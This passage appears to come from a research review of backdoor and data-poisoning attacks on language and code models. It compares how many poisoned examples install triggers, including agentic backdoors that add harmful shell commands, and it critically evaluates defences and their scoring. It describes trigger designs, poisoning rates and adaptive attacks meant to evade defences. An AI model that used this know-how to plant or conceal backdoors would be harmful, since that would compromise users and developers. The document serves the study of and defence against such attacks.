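*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Later experiments support this.

In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the model learned the simple behaviour of beginning its answer with "Sure" when the input contained the trigger. About 50 poisoned examples were enough to teach this in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

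A more complex behaviour required many more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on conversations about software engineering. The backdoor added a harmful command to the legitimate one the user had asked for. Across 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean conversations separately and counted a backdoor as installed if its ASR was at least 90%. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, and successful installation became common from about 1,000.

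The share of poisoned data did not predict success in these runs. The runs are a limited test of whether dataset size matters, because the number of clean conversations ranged only from 795 to 3,181. Clean data did affect false triggers. When there were at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors activated on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when there were fewer clean conversations.

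In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make a model output a harmful shell command. They measured the ASR after further training the model on clean data to act as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 32 answers contained the command. The ASR was zero in all five runs with 250 poisoned documents and at most 1.4% with 2,500. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest model's average ASR was 92.7% for one kind of trigger and 10.5% for another.

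The table brings together the tests that varied the amount of training data.

| Study | Behaviour | Amount of training data | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, pretraining | Gibberish | 6–260 billion tokens | 100 failed, 250 worked |
| Same, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switch to German | 1,000–100,000 examples | 50–90 needed |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Answer "Sure" | 1,000–10,000 examples | About 50 needed |
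| Pallakonda and colleagues | Added command | 795–3,181 clean conversations | None worked below 750 |
| Wang and colleagues | False code summary | 10,000–454,451 functions | 9 usually worked in 10,000; 20 mostly failed in 454,451 |

The number of poisoned examples needed varies too much between behaviours for 250 to serve as a general threshold. The pretraining study measured attack success before any further training, so Hu and colleagues' result does not refute it. In the pretraining study's own small follow-up tests, later training on clean answers removed most of the effect.

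### Whether the result holds for code

No published study appears to have pretrained models on code collections of different sizes, each with the same number of poisoned files, and then tested the code those models write. Hu and colleagues use a fixed command as the backdoor's target output, and they name vulnerabilities tailored to a user's own code as an open problem.

Wang and colleagues' experiment with 20 poisoned functions is the closest test on code, and it only partly agrees with the finding that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant across dataset sizes. For CodeT5 with the fixed trigger, the ASR stayed above 70% while the dataset tripled in size, then fell almost to zero when the dataset grew by another half. PLBART's backdoor was already gone at 100,000 functions. Twenty poisoned functions may be too close to the minimum needed. The text studies also found that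 attacks failed below a certain number of poisoned examples, and 100 poisoned functions might have worked at every dataset size.

Lee and colleagues' results don't rule out that the poisoning rate matters too. For clone detection with a renamed function as the trigger and randomly chosen examples, the average ASR was 22.7% with 56 poisoned pairs in 80,000 and 97.2% with 104. Those 104 pairs are about ten times as many poisoned examples as Wang and colleagues needed in a dataset of 10,000, but the rate is similar, around 0.1%. The tasks, models and training settings all differ, so the match could be a coincidence. Lee and colleagues could test whether the rate matters by training on 10,000 and 40,000 of the same pairs, with 104 poisoned each time, and repeating every run.

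## How defences are scored

A backdoor defence can act on the training data, the training process, user inputs, or the finished model. The table lists the main methods researchers have tried on code models, in that order.

| Method | What it receives | What it computes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Training set | An outlier score for each example | The defender removes the top scorers and retrains |
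| Activation clustering | Training set | Two groups of similar examples | The defender removes one group and retrains |
| CodeDetector | Training set and reliable test data | Words that damage a trained model's answers | The defender removes examples with those words and retrains |
| KillBadCode | Training set and a few clean functions | Words that make code less predictable | The defender removes examples with those words, then trains |
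| DeCE | Training set | A modified training loss | The defender trains with it and removes nothing |
| ONION | One input | Words that make the input less predictable | The software deletes them |
| OSeqL | One input | The model's answers with each line left out | The software warns the user |
| CodePurify | One input | The model's confidence with each name or statement masked | The software replaces the suspected trigger |
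| EliBadCode | Finished model and a few clean examples | A reconstructed trigger | The defender trains the model to ignore it |
| Weight signatures | Finished model | Differences between the weights for each label | The defender rejects the model |

Experimenters know which training examples they poisoned, so they can score a filter by counting:

- Recall = poisoned examples removed ÷ all poisoned examples
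- Precision = poisoned examples removed ÷ all examples removed
- False positive rate = clean examples removed ÷ all clean examples

They can also retrain the model on the remaining data and measure the attack success rate (ASR) again. This is the remaining ASR, which papers write as ASR-D or ASRD.

Suppose a training set of 10,000 functions includes 100 poisoned ones, and a filter removes 150 functions, 90 of them poisoned. The filter's recall is 90%, its precision 60% and its false positive rate 0.6%. But ten poisoned functions remain, and Wang and colleagues found that ten in 10,000 usually gave an ASR above 80%. A filter with 90% recall could leave the backdoor almost intact.

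The names of these scores are not standard. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) defines the false positive rate as the share of removed examples that are clean. By that definition, the filter above has a false positive rate of 40%, not 0.6%.

### Spectral signatures

Spectral signatures come from research on images. Poisoned examples all contain the trigger, so a model trained on them may represent them in a similar way and apart from other examples. The method has six steps:

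1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the model and record its hidden representation, a list of several hundred numbers.
3. Subtract the average representation from each one.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Give each example an outlier score, which is the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

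If R(x) is the representation of example x, R̄ the average and v the direction from step 4, then

outlier score = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².

For classification, steps 3 to 6 run separately for each label. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, who adapted the method to code, got better results with at least ten directions than with one.

Experimenters have to choose how many examples the method removes. By convention, they remove 1.5 times the number they poisoned, which leaves some room for error. A real defender would not know how many examples were poisoned, or whether any were. The method removes the chosen number of examples even from a clean dataset.

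### Eight poisoned functions in 10,000

Wang and colleagues tested spectral signatures on two of their Java summarisation datasets. One had eight poisoned functions among 10,000, enough for an ASR above 90% on CodeT5+ with each of their three triggers. The usual rule removes 12 functions from this dataset, so precision can't exceed 8 ÷ 12, or 67%. None of the removed functions was poisoned. The method also found none of the 20 poisoned functions in the other dataset, where the rule removes 30 of 300,000.

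Wang and colleagues gave the method the true poisoning rate. A defender who guessed 1% would remove 150 of the 10,000 functions and could reach a precision of at most 5.3%. Removing more functions might have caught some of the eight poisoned ones, but they did not test this.

The paper contrasts its result with earlier reports of more than 90% precision at a poisoning rate of 1%. Precision can't exceed about 67% when a defender removes 1.5 times as many examples as there are poisoned ones, so the earlier figures are probably recall, but the difference is large either way.

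The effect of group size on variance may explain part of this. If a share ε of the examples lies a distance d from the others in some direction, it adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. At the same distance, 8 examples in 10,000 add about a twelfth as much variance as 100 do, so they would have to lie about 3.5 times as far out to have the same influence on the direction found in step 4.

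The choice of model may also matter. The researchers took the representations from a CodeBERT model with an added decoder, but the victim models were CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART. They don't report whether the CodeBERT model had learned the backdoor. If it had not, its representations would contain little trace of the trigger.

Wang and colleagues also call the method impractical for 300,000 functions because its running time grows with the square of the number of functions. Using a covariance matrix in step 4 avoids this quadratic growth, because the matrix's size depends only on the length of the representations.

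### Tuning the filter

Le and colleagues tested whether different settings would improve spectral signatures. They varied the number of directions (from 1 to 50), the model that supplies the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5) and the share of data removed (10% or 15%). They tried all 28 combinations against nine attacks on Python summarisation with CodeSearchNet. The 252 tests took 1,260 GPU hours. Every attack had an ASR of 100% without a defence.

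The table gives the remaining ASR with the settings that most papers use, followed by the lowest from any of the 28 combinations.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 0% → 0% | 98.2% → 28.1% | 100% → 42.1% |
| Dead code from a grammar | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4.3% | 100% → 99.0% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 39.0% → 13.7% |

Le and colleagues report that the usual settings were not the best for six of the nine attacks, with an average improvement of 41.67 points. The remaining ASR improved in only five of those six, and the average improvement over all nine is about 28 points. They also chose the best settings after measuring the remaining ASR, which requires test inputs with the trigger. A defender has no such inputs, so the second number in each cell shows what the method can do with ideal settings.

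In Le and colleagues' tests, the method worked perfectly at a poisoning rate of 1% and often failed at 5% and 10%, while Wang and colleagues saw it fail at 0.08%. These results are compatible. At high rates, a filter has to catch nearly every poisoned example, because even a small remainder can sustain the backdoor. At very low rates, the poisoned examples barely affect the representations as a whole. If Le and colleagues trained on the full Python split, 1% is about 4,000 poisoned functions, compared with eight for Wang and colleagues. It is unclear how many functions Le and colleagues removed at 1%, because they describe the usual rule as removing 1.5 times the poisoning rate, but all 28 combinations remove at least 10% of the data.

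The recommendation is to use many directions for low poisoning rates and few for high ones. There is strong evidence for using many at low rates. At a 1% poisoning rate, the average remaining attack success rate was 10.8% with ten or more directions and 97.8% with fewer. At 5% and 10%, the average was lower with fewer directions, by 6.4 and 1.5 percentage points respectively, but both differences are well within the margins of error.

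To use this advice, a defender must estimate the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues suggest testing the model on held-out data from the same suspect source. A heavily poisoned source contains many copies of the false summary, and the backdoored model reproduces them exactly, so its BLEU score is unusually high. CodeBERT scored 17.7 on clean data and about 26 when 10% of the data was poisoned. At 1%, it scored between 17.4 and 19.5, so this check could not have revealed the smallest attacks.

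The remaining ASRs seem to come from small samples. Those for fixed dead code at 5% and 10% are consistent with a sample of only 57 triggered functions. A follow-up with Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, gives ASRs of 100%, 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The improvement from 25% to 12.5% could come from a single function out of eight. Even with the improved settings, the fixed trigger worked every time on this model at a poisoning rate of 1%.

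### Recall and what it misses

Measuring the remaining ASR requires retraining a model for every setting, so many studies report only recall. Le and colleagues found that recall predicted the remaining ASR poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.31 over all their tests. They propose using negative predictive value, the share of the examples kept by the defence that are clean, which had a correlation of 0.76.

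Their figures for the 5% attacks show why recall is not enough. For the best settings that remove 15% of the data, their results imply a recall of about 97% for fixed dead code and 94% for AFRAIDOOR. Yet the lowest remaining ASR was 28.1% for dead code and zero for AFRAIDOOR, even though the filter missed more AFRAIDOOR examples, because the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor.

The case for the new measure is weaker than the correlations suggest. For a given poisoning rate and share of data removed,

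negative predictive value = 1 − poisoning rate × (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − share removed).

The two measures must then rank any set of filters in the same order. Only two removal shares occur in the tests at 5% poisoning, so the rankings should still be similar. But the paper reports a correlation of −0.05 for recall and 0.57 for negative predictive value, a gap that the formula does not easily explain. Across all the tests, negative predictive value has an advantage because it depends on the poisoning rate. Both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned, so only an experimenter can calculate them.

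### Other filters for training data

Activation clustering also starts from the hidden representations of a model trained on the suspect data. It uses them to divide the examples into two groups by similarity and treats one group as poisoned. The defender does not need to know the poisoning rate, but the method produces two groups even if all the data is clean. Wang and colleagues report that, in the study that introduced AFRAIDOOR, activation clustering caught less than 1.24% of the poisoned examples when 0.5% of a summarisation dataset contained dead code.

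Li and colleagues published the CodeDetector defence together with their CodePoisoner attack. CodeDetector trains a model on the suspect data and finds the words that most influence the model's answers. It then adds each word to clean test code. If a word lowers the model's score by more than a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 0.3, the defender removes every training example that contains it.

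Testing one word at a time works poorly for longer triggers. In *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) poisoned a clone-detection dataset with grammar-based dead code. The whole dead-code statement reduced the backdoored model's F1 score almost to zero, but the most damaging single word, `sin`, lowered the score by only 0.01.

KillBadCode uses an n-gram model, which predicts each word of code from the few words before it, instead of training a neural network on the suspect data. It trains this model on a small number of clean functions. It then deletes each word from the suspect functions in turn and measures how much more predictable the code becomes. Deleting an ordinary word sometimes makes the code more predictable too, so the method adds up each word's effect over the whole dataset. It flags the words with the largest totals and removes every example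 that contains them.

Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode on defect detection, clone detection, code search and code repair, with five kinds of poisoning for each task. Without any information about the trigger or the poisoning rate, it averaged 100% recall and an 8.30% false positive rate. The fastest run took five minutes. A recall of 100% is much more informative than one of 95% because it leaves no poisoned examples from which a model could learn the backdoor.

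Even a low false positive rate can remove many clean examples, because they far outnumber the poisoned ones. If 100 of 10,000 functions are poisoned, a false positive rate of 8.3% removes 822 clean functions, and only about one in nine removed functions is poisoned. The method also removes some kinds of clean function more than others. If it flags `rb`, one of BadCode's suffixes, it removes clean functions that use `rb` to open a file in binary mode.

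A filter can make an attack stronger. Yang and colleagues, who designed DeCE, tested BKI, a filter that removes training examples containing suspicious keywords. On Lyra, a set of Python programs with database queries, BKI raised the attack success rate (ASR) against CodeBERT from 57.0% to 93.9%. The researchers suggest that such a filter can remove clean examples by mistake, which increases the share of poisoned ones.

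### Changing the training process

DeCE changes the training loss and leaves the data unchanged. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p for each token, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token in the training data. Its gradient with respect to p is −1/p, so a token with a very low p can have a very large influence on the weights. Yang and colleagues argue that this strengthens the effect of poisoned outputs, because those outputs contradict what the model has learned from clean examples. They also observed that models learn ordinary patterns first and the backdoor later. On Lyra, the ASR jumped to nearly 90% by the third pass over the data.

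DeCE first smooths the training label y by giving a little probability to every token in the vocabulary. If V is the size of the vocabulary and ε is usually 0.1, the smoothed label is

y′ = (1 − ε)y + ε/V.

It then mixes the model's prediction with this label:

p′ = αᵉ p + (1 − αᵉ) y′,

where e is the number of the current epoch and α is slightly below 1, by default 0.99. The loss is the cross-entropy between y′ and p′. Because p′ always contains some of the label, it cannot fall to zero. Ignoring the smoothing, the size of the gradient cannot exceed αᵉ ÷ (1 − αᵉ), which is 99 in the first epoch and about 4.5 in the twentieth. With ordinary cross-entropy, a token with a probability of 0.0001 has a gradient of 10,000.

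The formula does not distinguish a poisoned example from a rare but correct one, so DeCE could also slow the learning of unusual code. Tests therefore need to report clean performance alongside the remaining ASR, because a model that writes little usable code also writes few attacks. Another method in the comparison, which limits how closely the model fits its training data, eliminated the backdoor on Lyra but lowered CodeBERT's BLEU score from 55.8 to 33.7.

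In the main tests, Yang and colleagues trained five models on Lyra, Pisces (the Java counterpart of Lyra) and Bugs2Fix. With DeCE, the ASR was zero in 43 of 45 combinations of model, corpus and trigger, and 0.05% in the other two. DeCE usually reduced output quality only slightly, but some drops were larger. On Lyra with a single trigger word, CodeT5 scored 71.7 on BLEU and 73.6 on CodeBLEU with DeCE, compared with 75.3 and 80.1 for an unpoisoned model.

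Another test used a larger training set, CodeHarmony, and evaluated the models on HumanEval. DeCE reduced CodeLlama 7B's ASR from 63.4% to 1.2%, or two of the 164 problems. With DeCE, 31.7% of the model's answers passed the unit tests, close to the unpoisoned model's 32.9%. The paper gives the poisoning rate for this test as 1%, 5% and 10% in different places.

DeCE also scored a remaining ASR of exactly zero on two classification tasks, which is harder to believe. On one of them, recognising poorly designed code, the models get about 15% of clean examples wrong, and by the usual formula some of those ordinary errors should count as successful attacks. The experimenters may have counted successes differently, but they don't explain how.

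Raising α improves the BLEU score but also lets more of the backdoor through. A defender can measure only the BLEU score, so tuning α on clean data would tend to weaken the protection.

### Checking inputs

The next three defences leave a possibly backdoored model as it is and examine each input before the model answers.

ONION uses the language model GPT-2 to measure how unpredictable an input is, then deletes each word in turn and measures again. If the input becomes more predictable without a word, ONION treats that word as a trigger and removes it. This test is poorly suited to code. In an example from Sun and colleagues, who replaced GPT-2 with a model trained on code, ONION flagged the ordinary words `static` and `uint8_t` but none of the words in the inserted dead code.

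OSeqL leaves out one line at a time and checks whether leaving out any of them changes the model's answer unusually. It works only for classification and was designed for dead code.

CodePurify masks each name and statement in turn and records how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. In code with a trigger, one element should account for most of the change, while in clean code many elements contribute. It measures this concentration with entropy, which is low when one element dominates. If the entropy falls below a threshold, CodeBERT replaces the suspected trigger with something that fits the surrounding code.

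*CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared all three with spectral signatures and activation clustering on Devign, BigCloneBench and Bugs2Fix, using four triggers and poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. The table gives the average remaining ASR for CodeBERT over the eight attacks on each task. The last row gives the rates that Lee and colleagues measured for unpoisoned models on Devign and BigCloneBench.

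| Defence | Defect detection | Clone detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 65.5% | 100% | 74.9% |
| Activation clustering | 69.4% | 91.0% | 14.6% |
| ONION | 74.5% | 96.7% | 47.6% |
| OSeqL | 63.8% | 57.3% | not applicable |
| CodePurify | 44.2% | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Unpoisoned model | 51–63%, depending on the trigger | about 8% | practically zero |

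A remaining ASR of 65.5% in the first column does not necessarily mean that the defence failed, because a model without a backdoor would score nearly as high, as the last row shows. With spectral signatures, six of the eight results on Devign lie between 50% and 64%, where no backdoor is visible, and the other two are 80.8% and 99.0%. The method seems to have removed the backdoor completely in six cases and failed in two, which the average does not show. Activation clustering on repair follows the same pattern, with seven results of 12% or less and one of 98%.

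CodePurify's 44.2% is lower than the unpoisoned model's rate, so removing the trigger cannot fully explain it if that rate is a valid reference here. With CodeT5 on Devign, the ASR remaining after CodePurify was only 4.3%. The defended system therefore correctly classified about 96% of the vulnerable functions that contained a trigger, but only 60% of clean functions. The backdoored CodeT5 may classify nearly every function without a trigger as vulnerable. Alternatively, CodePurify, which replaces the element with the most influence on the answer, may tend to reverse answers whether or not there is a backdoor. The undefended model's false trigger rate would help to decide between these explanations. It should be around 4% if the first is right, and much higher if the second is.

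Clone detection is a better test because the reference is low. CodePurify's 18.0% is close to it there, and spectral signatures clearly failed.

CodePurify's published threshold is difficult to interpret. In a function with 20 names and statements, the printed formula gives an entropy of 3.00 if all of them matter equally and 2.95 if only one matters, so the recommended threshold of 0.1 would never flag this function. Mu and colleagues also report that clean accuracy rises with the threshold, although a higher threshold should make the defence alter more clean code. They probably used a different scale from the one they describe, and repeating the test would require their code.

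Defences also differ in how much they reduce performance on clean inputs. ONION cut CodeBERT's BLEU score on repair from 83.3 to 47.8, because deleting words often breaks code. Activation clustering lowered accuracy on Devign from 62.5% to 57.4%. Always answering "not vulnerable" would score 54% on this test set, so the model lost about 60% of its advantage over that constant answer. CodePurify lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

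The methods also differ in when they add computing time. Detection and retraining with the two data filters took an average of one hour for the defect detection task and 24 hours for the repair task, but the filters then added no time to each answer. CodePurify needs no retraining but takes 0.21 seconds to check a function that the model alone would classify in 0.01 seconds.

### Examining a finished model

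Someone who downloads a model usually gets no training data and doesn't know the trigger. EliBadCode tries to reconstruct the trigger. Chen and colleagues called this defence the state of the art in June 2026. By their account, it first narrows the vocabulary to words that could be valid names in the programming language. It then finds suitable positions in a few clean examples and adjusts the words there until the model gives the attacker's output. Finally, it retrains the model so that the reconstructed trigger no longer works. Experimenters score EliBadCode by the remaining ASR or, in code search, by the average rank.

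The method needs clean examples and access to the model's weights. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* suggests that a defender without such access could first train a copy that imitates the model, but does not test this. Someone who starts from a suspect dataset would have to train a backdoored model first, which takes extra time.

Reconstructing a trigger from a model does not prove that anyone planted it. Chen and colleagues used EliBadCode's search to find the "natural backdoors" described earlier in models they had trained on clean data. A detector that rejects every model with an effective trigger would therefore reject some unpoisoned ones, so its score should include a false positive rate on clean models.

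TrojanedCM supplies 72 models for such tests, of which 27 are clean and 45 are poisoned. The poisoned models have triggers in 2% to 5% of their training data. Hussain and colleagues fine-tuned the models from nine versions of CodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeT5+, with up to 770 million parameters, and published all the weights. The tasks are defect detection on Devign, clone detection on BigCloneBench and code generation on CONCODE. In the poisoned generation models, the word "exit" in a description makes the model add a command that ends the program. The attack succeeds on 98% to 100% of inputs when the word and the command have fixed positions, and on 75% to 98% when the positions are random.

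The collection has two limits as a test of backdoor detectors. Each pretrained model has only one clean version per task, so a detector might mistake ordinary variation between training runs for a backdoor without anyone noticing. The two CodeT5+ defect-detection models with the low ASRs discussed earlier also may not contain a working backdoor, so a detector that labels them clean may be right.

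Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, used this collection to test a method from image research. In some backdoored image models, the final layer's weights for the attacker's label are noticeably larger than those for other labels. A defender could spot this difference without running the model. Hussain and colleagues plotted these weights for 27 poisoned defect and clone detectors, and for eight more in which they had trained only the final layer. The curves for the two labels overlapped in every plot.

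This is reasonably convincing for the 27 fully trained models, since nearly all of them have strong backdoors. But the researchers judged the plots by eye and gave no detection rate. They suggest that larger models spread a backdoor over more weights, and that code triggers leave less trace because they are subtler than image filters. The number of labels could also matter, because when there are only two, neither can stand out from a larger group.

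The test with only the final layer trained adds little evidence. Four of the eight models in this test used renamed variables as the trigger and had attack success rates between 61% and 74%, but their accuracy on clean code was only 55% to 57%. Without a clean model for comparison, it is unclear whether they had learned a backdoor.

### Clean data and a poisoned encoder

Filters for training data are designed for attacks that tamper with that data. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, from the 2026 ICSE software engineering conference, describes an attack that poisons a pretrained encoder instead. The attacker publishes the encoder, developers fine-tune it on clean data, and the finished model inherits the backdoor. The multi-target attack described earlier also planted backdoors during pretraining, and they survived fine-tuning on clean data.

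The average attack success rate (ASR) was 91.62% across three pretrained models and three tasks, while performance on clean inputs fell by 1.26%. Popular defences did not flag inputs containing the trigger.

The usual scores for data filters don't work for this attack. There are no poisoned examples to find, so recall is undefined and every example a filter removes is a false positive. Defences that check inputs or examine the finished model look where the attack could be noticed, but the result shows that looking there is not enough. A benchmark that only poisons fine-tuning data cannot measure protection against this attack.

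### Familiar attacks and attackers who adapt

Most defences work best against the attacks they were designed for. OSeqL looks for suspicious lines, and on BigCloneBench with CodeBERT it reduced the ASR of grammar-based dead code to 10–19%. When the trigger was a changed name, the ASR on the same task was still at least 97%.

CodePurify covers triggers in both names and statements because it masks the two separately. When Mu and colleagues switched off either kind of masking, the defence became much weaker against the corresponding trigger. They tested only changed names and fixed or grammar-based dead code. They did not test two other CodePoisoner triggers, the rewriting into equivalent code that Ye and colleagues use, or AFRAIDOOR, which changes many names in one function. CodePurify's high scores therefore apply to triggers that sit in a single name or statement.

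A small change to an attack can make a fairly effective defence fail, so testing only one version can be misleading. On Lyra, ONION reduced CodeT5's ASR from 97.0% to 32.1% when the meaningless trigger word appeared once in the description. When the word appeared three times, the ASR with ONION was still 97.6%. Yang and colleagues explain that ONION is good at finding single trigger words but not repeated ones.

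The repeated word in this experiment was not designed to defeat ONION. An adaptive attacker would know which defence is in use and choose an attack accordingly, so a test of adaptive attacks should let the attack's designer see the defence first. It should report the highest ASR that remains after the defence across a stated number of attempts, rather than an average over older attacks. The attacks would still need to stay within limits on the poisoning rate and the loss of clean performance, or the comparison would mean little.

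Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows about DeCE might overcome it by poisoning more of the data, but that this would also make the tampering easier to notice. They did not test this, and their main experiments stop at 5% poisoned data for Lyra and Pisces and 1% for Bugs2Fix. Raising the rate until the remaining ASR exceeds the clean-model reference would show how much poisoned data DeCE can tolerate.

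## Whether results from different papers can be compared

When a paper claims that one attack or defence beats another, its authors have usually run every method themselves. Comparing methods from different papers requires checking how similar the experiments were. The table describes seven attack and defence papers from 2022 to 2026. Two have a first author named Yang, so the table also names the methods.

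| Paper | Corpus and subset | Victim models | Triggers | Lowest poisoning rate in the main results | What counts as a success | Result for an unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2022 (CodePoisoner) | Devign, BigCloneBench, Bugs2Fix | CodeBERT and older networks | Names, dead code and others | 2% | For defect detection, the trigger changes "defective" to "non-defective" | Printed as 0%, apparently by convention |
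| Sun and colleagues, 2023 (BadCode) | Python part of CodeSearchNet | CodeBERT, CodeT5 | Suffix on a name | 5.1% | A snippet from halfway down the list moves up | Measured |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 (AFRAIDOOR) | 300,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet | CodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 | Names fitted to each input | 5% | Output matches a fixed text exactly | Should be near zero |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 (DeCE) | Lyra, Pisces, Bugs2Fix | CodeBERT, CodeT5 and others | Words in the description, names, dead code | 0.1% | Output contains the target code | Left out (a dash) |
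| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 to 454,451 Java functions from CodeSearchNet | CodeT5, CodeT5+, PLBART | Three kinds of dead code | 0.004% | Output matches a fixed sentence exactly | Should be near zero |
| Ye and colleagues, 2025 | Devign, BigCloneBench, Bugs2Fix and others | CodeBERT, CodeT5, StarCoder | Equivalent rewriting | 1% | Left out, except that test inputs contain the trigger | 0% or a dash |
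| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | Devign, 80,000 pairs from BigCloneBench, Bugs2Fix | CodeBERT, sometimes CodeT5 | Three kinds of dead code, a renamed function, a rewritten number | 0.07% | Vulnerable function called "safe", clone called "not a clone", or exact match with faulty code | Measured for each trigger in classification |

Training settings differ too. Wang and colleagues trained for ten passes over the data with a batch size of 1. Lee and colleagues used a batch size of 32 and write that fine-tuning converges within three to five passes. Ye and colleagues mention three passes for one experiment but give no batch size or number of runs. Of the seven papers, the one by Lee and colleagues reports variation between runs most clearly, giving standard deviations over three or five runs per setting.

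Papers that use the same corpus name and similar poisoning rates can still poison very different numbers of examples. Ye and colleagues describe BigCloneBench as 1,731,860 pairs, 80% of them for training, so poisoning 1% would mean about 13,900 pairs. Lee and colleagues' highest rate for this corpus was 0.23%, or 184 pairs. The first rate is about four times the second, but it would poison about 75 times as many pairs.

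### One measure on two scales

The attack success rate (ASR) on Devign does not mean the same thing in these last two papers. With 1% of the data poisoned, one of Ye and colleagues' weakest triggers, replacing `i++` with `++i`, had an ASR of 6.0%. In Lee and colleagues' study, an unpoisoned model had an ASR between 51% and 63%.

A failed backdoor should therefore score around 50% or more under the usual formula. Ye and colleagues almost certainly excluded functions that the model classified as safe without the trigger, though they don't mention doing so. An ASR of 60% would indicate a fairly strong backdoor on their scale, but could mean almost no backdoor on Lee and colleagues' scale.

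Some of these tests also used few functions, judging by the percentages. Ye and colleagues' main results are consistent with 117 test functions for the `++i` trigger and 79 for the `do-while` trigger, out of 2,732 in the full test set. Each trigger works only on functions containing code it can rewrite, so each was tested on a different small selection, in which one function changes the result by about one percentage point.

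### Four answers in one paper

Differences between papers are easier to judge when compared with differences within a single paper. Ye and colleagues report the ASR of a rearranged `for` loop in four tables, all for CodeBERT trained on Devign. With 1% of the data poisoned, the ASR is 58.6%, 74.8%, 77.4% and 86.3%. With 10% poisoned, it is 61.0%, 84.7% and 93.7% in three of the tables.

The paper doesn't explain these gaps. Separate training runs, different numbers of passes or copying errors could have caused them. One gap was 28 points, with no stated change in corpus, model, trigger or poisoning rate, so a gap of 10 or 20 points between two papers is weak evidence that one attack is better.

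### AFRAIDOOR in four papers

At least three later papers reran AFRAIDOOR, so it is a good test of how well results carry over between papers. The table gives its ASR against CodeBERT without any defence.

| Paper | Task and language | 0.1% poisoned | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, first report | Summaries, Python | – | – | – | 98.5% | – |
| Le and colleagues | Summaries, Python | – | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |
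| Ye and colleagues | Summaries, Java | – | – | – | – | 95.6% |
| Same | Summaries, Go | – | – | – | – | 99.4% |
| Same | Summaries, JavaScript | – | – | – | – | 74.2% |
| Same | Summaries, PHP | – | – | – | – | 99.8% |
| Same | Defect detection, C | – | – | 88.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Same | Clone detection, Java | – | – | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Same | Translation, Java to C# | – | – | 97.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
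| Same | Repair, Java | – | – | 88.2% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Yang and colleagues (DeCE) | Repair, Java | 32.5% | 66.2% | 90.8% | – | – |

At 1% and above, the attack works nearly every time in most of the results. JavaScript is the main exception. Fixed dead code and a suffix on names also did worse in JavaScript than in the other three languages, so the cause is probably the data, not AFRAIDOOR.

Oddly, the ASR that Ye and colleagues report for repair does not rise with the poisoning rate, so something other than a shortage of poisoned examples must be limiting it to 88%. Some functions may have too few names to change, but AFRAIDOOR reached 100% on the same task with CodeT5 and StarCoder, so missing triggers alone are an unlikely explanation.

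The attack labelled "AFRAIDOOR" also differs somewhat between rows. According to Yang and colleagues, it trains a small helper model on clean data and then picks new names that push this model towards the attacker's target. Moving the attack from summaries to defect detection changes the helper model's task and the attacker's target, so the names change too. Ye and colleagues do not describe how they adapted it.

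The change matters most for defect detection, where names chosen to make a model answer "safe" might work even on an unpoisoned model. Ye and colleagues did not test them on one, so nobody can tell how much of the 88.4% comes from the backdoor.

### Three papers on the same repair task

The most closely matched experiments across papers are on code repair, with the small version of Bugs2Fix as the dataset and CodeBERT as the victim model. Three of the papers tested two triggers in this setup, dead code and changed names.

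| Paper and trigger | 0.1% poisoned | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (DeCE), unused variable | 47.0% | – | – | 91.8% | 96.7% |
| Lee and colleagues, always-false conditional | – | 57.8% | 98.2% | – | – |
| Ye and colleagues, dead code | – | – | – | – | 100% |
| Yang and colleagues (DeCE), renamed function | 61.1% | – | – | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Lee and colleagues, renamed function | – | 50.7% | 94.5% | – | – |
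| Ye and colleagues, suffix on names | – | – | – | – | 98.2% |

The picture is fairly consistent. Attacks succeed about half the time at 0.1% or 0.2%, and more than nine times in ten at 1%.

The details agree less well. Lee and colleagues' attacks did better at 0.3% than those in the DeCE paper did at 0.5%, even though Lee and colleagues required an exact match. One likely reason is that their poisoned models had to write the same faulty code every time, which is usually easier to learn than adding an infinite loop to the code for each function, as the models in the DeCE paper had to do. Chance may also have played a part, since Lee and colleagues' results at 0.2% had standard deviations of 30 points or more.

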